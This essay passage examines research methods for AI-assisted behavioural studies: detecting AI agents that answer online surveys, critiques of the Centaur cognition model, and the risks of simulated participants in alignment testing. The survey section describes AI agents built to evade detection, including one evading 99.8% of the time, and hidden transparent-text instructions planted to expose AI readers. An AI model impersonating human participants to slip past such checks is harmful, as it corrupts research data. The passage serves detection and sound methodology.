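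### Stakes, time and new models

Sabour's participants were choosing products for an imaginary user, so they lost nothing if they chose badly. Researchers usually address this by attaching real payments to choices, though that doesn't always change the conclusion. In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, AI outperformed professional canvassers both when people rated policies and when they gave real money to charity, although these tasks differ in more than whether money was involved.

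Paying participants may do little to change their behaviour if the sums are tiny. Refusing an unfair offer cost Treiman's participants less than a cent on average. Even if the researchers had paid the round chosen for payment in full, refusing $3 would have cost an average of 12.5 cents, which is trivial next to the money at stake in a mortgage decision.

Short studies can exaggerate an effect or miss it. In Hackenburg's experiments, most of the AI's effect on opinions faded within months. Glickman and Sharot's participants picked up a bias that grew with repetition, so a shorter experiment would have found less of it. Field trials, such as Velez and colleagues' eight-week study of political persuasion, follow people through ordinary use.

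The longer a study takes, the more likely its AI is to be out of date. Xu and Malkin studied people who use AI to answer surveys in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). They collected their data in July and August 2025, and every major provider released new models before they had finished the analysis. Their best sign of AI use was copying and pasting. By February 2026, companies were selling agents that operate a web browser by themselves, and Claude's agent filled in the survey without triggering any copy, paste or keyboard event. Xu and Malkin could still recognise it by the lack of keystrokes, but a researcher who looked only for pasting would have missed it.

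The remedy is to repeat a study with several models, and again when new ones come out. This is much cheaper if the researchers keep their materials and software, so that they only have to change the model and recruit new participants.

### Participants who let AI answer

The choice of participants alone can change a result. For example, debate between AI systems helped people with mainstream views on COVID-19 much more than it helped sceptics. Researchers therefore try to recruit broader samples, but they increasingly have to check whether participants wrote the answers themselves.

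Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people in the United States about privacy and drones, recruiting them through Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), two websites where people take part in studies for pay. The survey software recorded what people typed, copied and pasted. The researchers flagged anyone who copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted text as often as there were open questions, or who admitted using AI. On the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on MTurk.

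When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the 153 unflagged participants. When asked the shape of a red ball, most flagged participants wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while most others wrote "round" or "circle". However, about 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from MTurk and nearly all the unflagged ones came from Prolific, so some of these differences may be between the two websites' users rather than between AI and people.

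Preventing AI use proved harder than detecting it. When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting on MTurk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. When people on Prolific were asked not to use AI, the number flagged fell from four in 50 to none, which could easily be chance. The request did stop some AI agents. Claude's agent refused to fill in the version of the survey with this request in all 30 attempts, and Gemini's agent refused every version.

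Westwood's *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) made the danger of agents widely known. According to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*, Westwood built an agent that evaded detection 99.8% of the time and cost about five cents per survey, compared with $1.50 for a person. This result did not show how many agents were taking surveys.

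Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to count them. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, which showed how often each test wrongly flagged a human. Five tests worked well:

- Typing that was too fast or too even, or that involved very few keystrokes.
- A question that an AI can answer but hardly any person could.
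- Two hidden instructions, in transparent text that only an AI would read, to give an unlikely answer.
- Google's reCAPTCHA, which scores how human a visitor's behaviour looks.

At least one of these tests flagged 2.4% of the people tested in person, 6% of participants on Prolific and 41% on MTurk, with rates on five other platforms in between. If the tests caught every AI and wrongly flagged 2.4% of people on every platform, the true share of participants who were AI would be (0.06 − 0.024)/(1 − 0.024), or about 4%, on Prolific and about 40% on MTurk. An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that they never caught, but the agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1.

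A study funded by Prolific, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, found less AI. It flagged 16% of 400 responses from MTurk and fewer than 1% of about 4,800 from other providers, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and hadn't let outsiders examine its detection tool. The objection is fair, but Zhang and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between their figures for Prolific and for people tested in person.

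The estimates for MTurk (84%, 41% and 16%) differ partly because the researchers counted different things. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who get help from AI with their answers from AI agents that complete a survey on their own. (One of these researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it.) Xu and Malkin counted anyone who seemed to use AI for at least one open answer, while the Prolific study looked for agents. Copying and pasting alone is a poor measure of either. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question, but people also do this for reasons other than using AI.

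AI answers can change a study's conclusions. When Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, the average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people tested in person. Without the answers flagged as AI, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, no longer significantly different from the in-person average. But some flagged participants may have been real people who use AI for surveys because they think it is fine. Removing them would make a sample look more hostile to AI than the public is, a particular problem for studies of what people want from AI.

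### Centaur

Some researchers propose using AI participants on purpose, since a model costs little to run, does not tire and can take part in thousands of experiments. The best-known candidate is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025).

Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. They collected 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices, and rewrote each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw and what they chose. They then fine-tuned Llama to predict the choices by adding new parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original number, and training only those. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

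Centaur's score is the average of −log p over all the choices people made, where p is the probability Centaur gave to each choice. An average of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.44, or 64%. The table converts the main results to typical probabilities in this way. The specialised models are psychologists' formulas for particular tasks.

| What was new to Centaur | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
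|---|---|---|---|
| The people | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| The story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| The structure (three options in a gambling task instead of two) | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| The subject (logical reasoning) | 19% | 15% | none |

Centaur also predicted people's choices well in six other kinds of experiment that were not in its training data, including moral decisions and economic games. This is good evidence that it learned more than the answers to 160 experiments. But the comparison with specialised models somewhat favours Centaur, because psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately, and Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everyone. They also acknowledge that most of the data come from people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries.

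### Predicting a choice and behaving like a person

A model that predicts people's choices well can still be a poor substitute for those people. Suppose a woman chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The left one pays more at first and the right one pays more after round 50, so she switches once. A program that always guesses she will repeat her last choice is right 98 times out of 99. But the program would never switch if it played the game itself.

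Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a similar weakness in Centaur. They had it play a game like this one, adding its own choices to the record instead of a person's. In some runs it kept choosing the same machine after the other had become better. Llama predicted choices less well than Centaur, but its switching was closer to that of a psychologist's formula for learning, which the study used as its standard instead of data from people. In another game, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not.

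Binz and colleagues had tested Centaur on that second game and reported that it earned about as much as people and explored in a similar way. The two teams measured different aspects of its play, and a model can match people's average earnings without responding to the number of rounds as they do. That mismatch matters more to a researcher who wants to use the model in place of human participants than to a company that wants to predict a customer's next choice from her earlier ones.

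Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, questioned whether Centaur understands the experiments at all. They took four tasks on which it did especially well and removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four. On two of them, it did so even when it saw only the sequence of earlier choices. But it did better with the original instructions, so it was using them to some extent.

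Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns. Its result when given only a person's earlier choices supports this, since a model could do well there by noticing that people repeat or alternate. The test with an instruction to answer "J" is weaker evidence, because the transcript showed a person who often chose something else. A good predictor should have concluded that the person wasn't following the instruction.

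Other critics object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether matching people's behaviour shows that a model shares their mental processes. A model can stand in for people without thinking as they do if it gives the same answers, but researchers who don't know why the answers match have less reason to expect them to match in a new situation.

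The closest thing to a reply from Centaur's creators is *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026), which several of them wrote with one of Namazova's co-authors. The paper accepts that Centaur sometimes differs from people but argues that Centaur can still help to find theories about them. The researchers tested this with choices between two products, each with up to five ratings of differing reliability. AI agents proposed rival theories of how people choose, designed experiments to tell them apart, ran the experiments on Centaur and rewrote the losing theory. After 25 rounds, the researchers tested the two surviving theories on ten experiments with real people.

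The better theory's predictions of the share of people who would choose each product were typically off by about 14 percentage points, compared with 33 and 40 points for two classic theories. Theories that the same system had developed with human participants were off by about 13 points, but they had an advantage because they came from those same ten experiments.

This is a success for simulation, though the classic theories were easy to beat. One predicts that people choose the product that scores higher on the most reliable rating on which the products differ, and the other that they choose the product that scores higher on more ratings, so both ignore the size of the differences. A simple weighted sum of the ratings would have been harder to beat. The task also resembled some of Centaur's training data. Jagadish and colleagues recommend switching to human participants when the remaining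 theories make similar predictions or the experiments become less like Centaur's training data.

### Helpful models are less like people

Most researchers who simulate participants use ordinary chatbots. Developers make these from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and turn it into an assistant through post-training, which includes training on human feedback and practice at reasoning. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions, using the team's collection of human data, which it expanded to 208,021 people and about 26 million responses.

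Post-training made the models worse at predicting people in almost every comparison. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. These effects are small but have grown. In successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap for instruction-following models rose from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16, so a test of only the oldest generation would have found almost no effect. Meanwhile, the base models got better at predicting people.

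Post-trained models may match people less well partly because their answers vary less, but that can't be the whole reason. If post-training only made a model's most likely answer even more likely, that answer would match people's as often as before, but it matched less often. The gap was largest for language and reasoning tasks. People make systematic mistakes in reasoning, and developers train models to avoid them, so a model can become less human-like by doing what its users want.

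Post-training doesn't necessarily have this effect. It depends on whether the training rewards good answers or humanlike ones. Centaur, a further-trained model, predicted people's behaviour better than its base model did, even on tasks that weren't in its training data.

A common way to make a chatbot more human-like is to give it a persona, such as a 35-year-old woman with a degree. Binz and colleagues gave models the age, gender, nationality, education and other details of real participants. This barely changed how well the models predicted those individuals, with differences between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. *Simulating Public Opinion* likewise argues that demographic facts are often not enough to capture people's opinions, and adds moral views and attitudes to the profiles. These findings give reason to doubt the suggestion in *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026)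 that researchers could simulate a person such as a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits. That paper does require researchers to keep checking the simulator against new human data.

Results also depend on which model plays the participant, so researchers using different models could reach quite different conclusions about how people behave. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) scores models on whether they reproduce established findings about people. On strategic tasks, GPT-5 Nano scored between 0.39 and 0.65 depending on the set-up, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 0.21 and 0.32.

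### When both sides of the comparison are models

Simulated participants are especially risky in alignment research. A psychologist who uses a language model in place of people to study memory risks getting a fact about memory wrong. But if a researcher uses one in place of people to check whether an AI agrees with them, she may only find out whether two language models agree.

Suppose a researcher uses a simulated public in place of people to measure how often an AI agrees with most people on 100 two-option dilemmas. The AI gives the same answer as most people in 70 and the simulated public does in 80, but she doesn't know these figures because she has asked only the two models. If the 20 dilemmas where the simulated public differs from most people are all among the AI's 30, the models disagree on only ten, and she reports 90% agreement with people when the true figure is 70%. If the models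 never differ from most people on the same dilemma, they disagree on 50 and she reports 50%.

The AI being tested and the model simulating the public are more likely to share errors than chance would suggest, because models learn from much of the same text and developers train them in similar ways. These shared errors are the most important ones for an alignment test to find. If both models predict that people approve of something most people reject, the simulated answers will match the AI's mistake and appear to confirm it.

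Using a base model or Centaur would reduce the overlap from post-training, but not the overlap from the training text. A model trained on old experiments also can't be relied on to show how people will respond to an AI they haven't used yet, or how a year of using it will change them.

Surveys contaminated with AI answers have the same flaw, though the researchers never meant to simulate participants. If a model writes 40% of the answers and 90% of those agree with the AI, while 70% of the answers from people do, the survey will show 78% agreement. Developers who pay online workers to rate a model's responses face a similar risk, because when workers ask a chatbot for its opinion, the model is trained on the chatbot's judgments instead of theirs.

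### Using simulation to prepare an experiment

Simulation is still useful before a study begins. A researcher can test her survey on a simulated participant to find broken links, contradictory instructions and ambiguous questions. She can also try many sets of payoffs and pick those for which rival theories predict different choices, as Jagadish and colleagues' system did. If the simulation is inaccurate, she may run a poor experiment, but its results will still come from people.

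Binz and colleagues also suggest using Centaur to find designs that need fewer participants. This is riskier, because the required number depends heavily on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a researcher needs roughly 16/d² people in each. If d is 0.4 in a simulation, she will recruit 100 people per group. If the true value for people is 0.2, she needs 400 per group, and with only 100 her chance of detecting the effect is about 29%. A small pilot with real people won't measure d precisely either, so planning for the smallest effect that would matter is safer.
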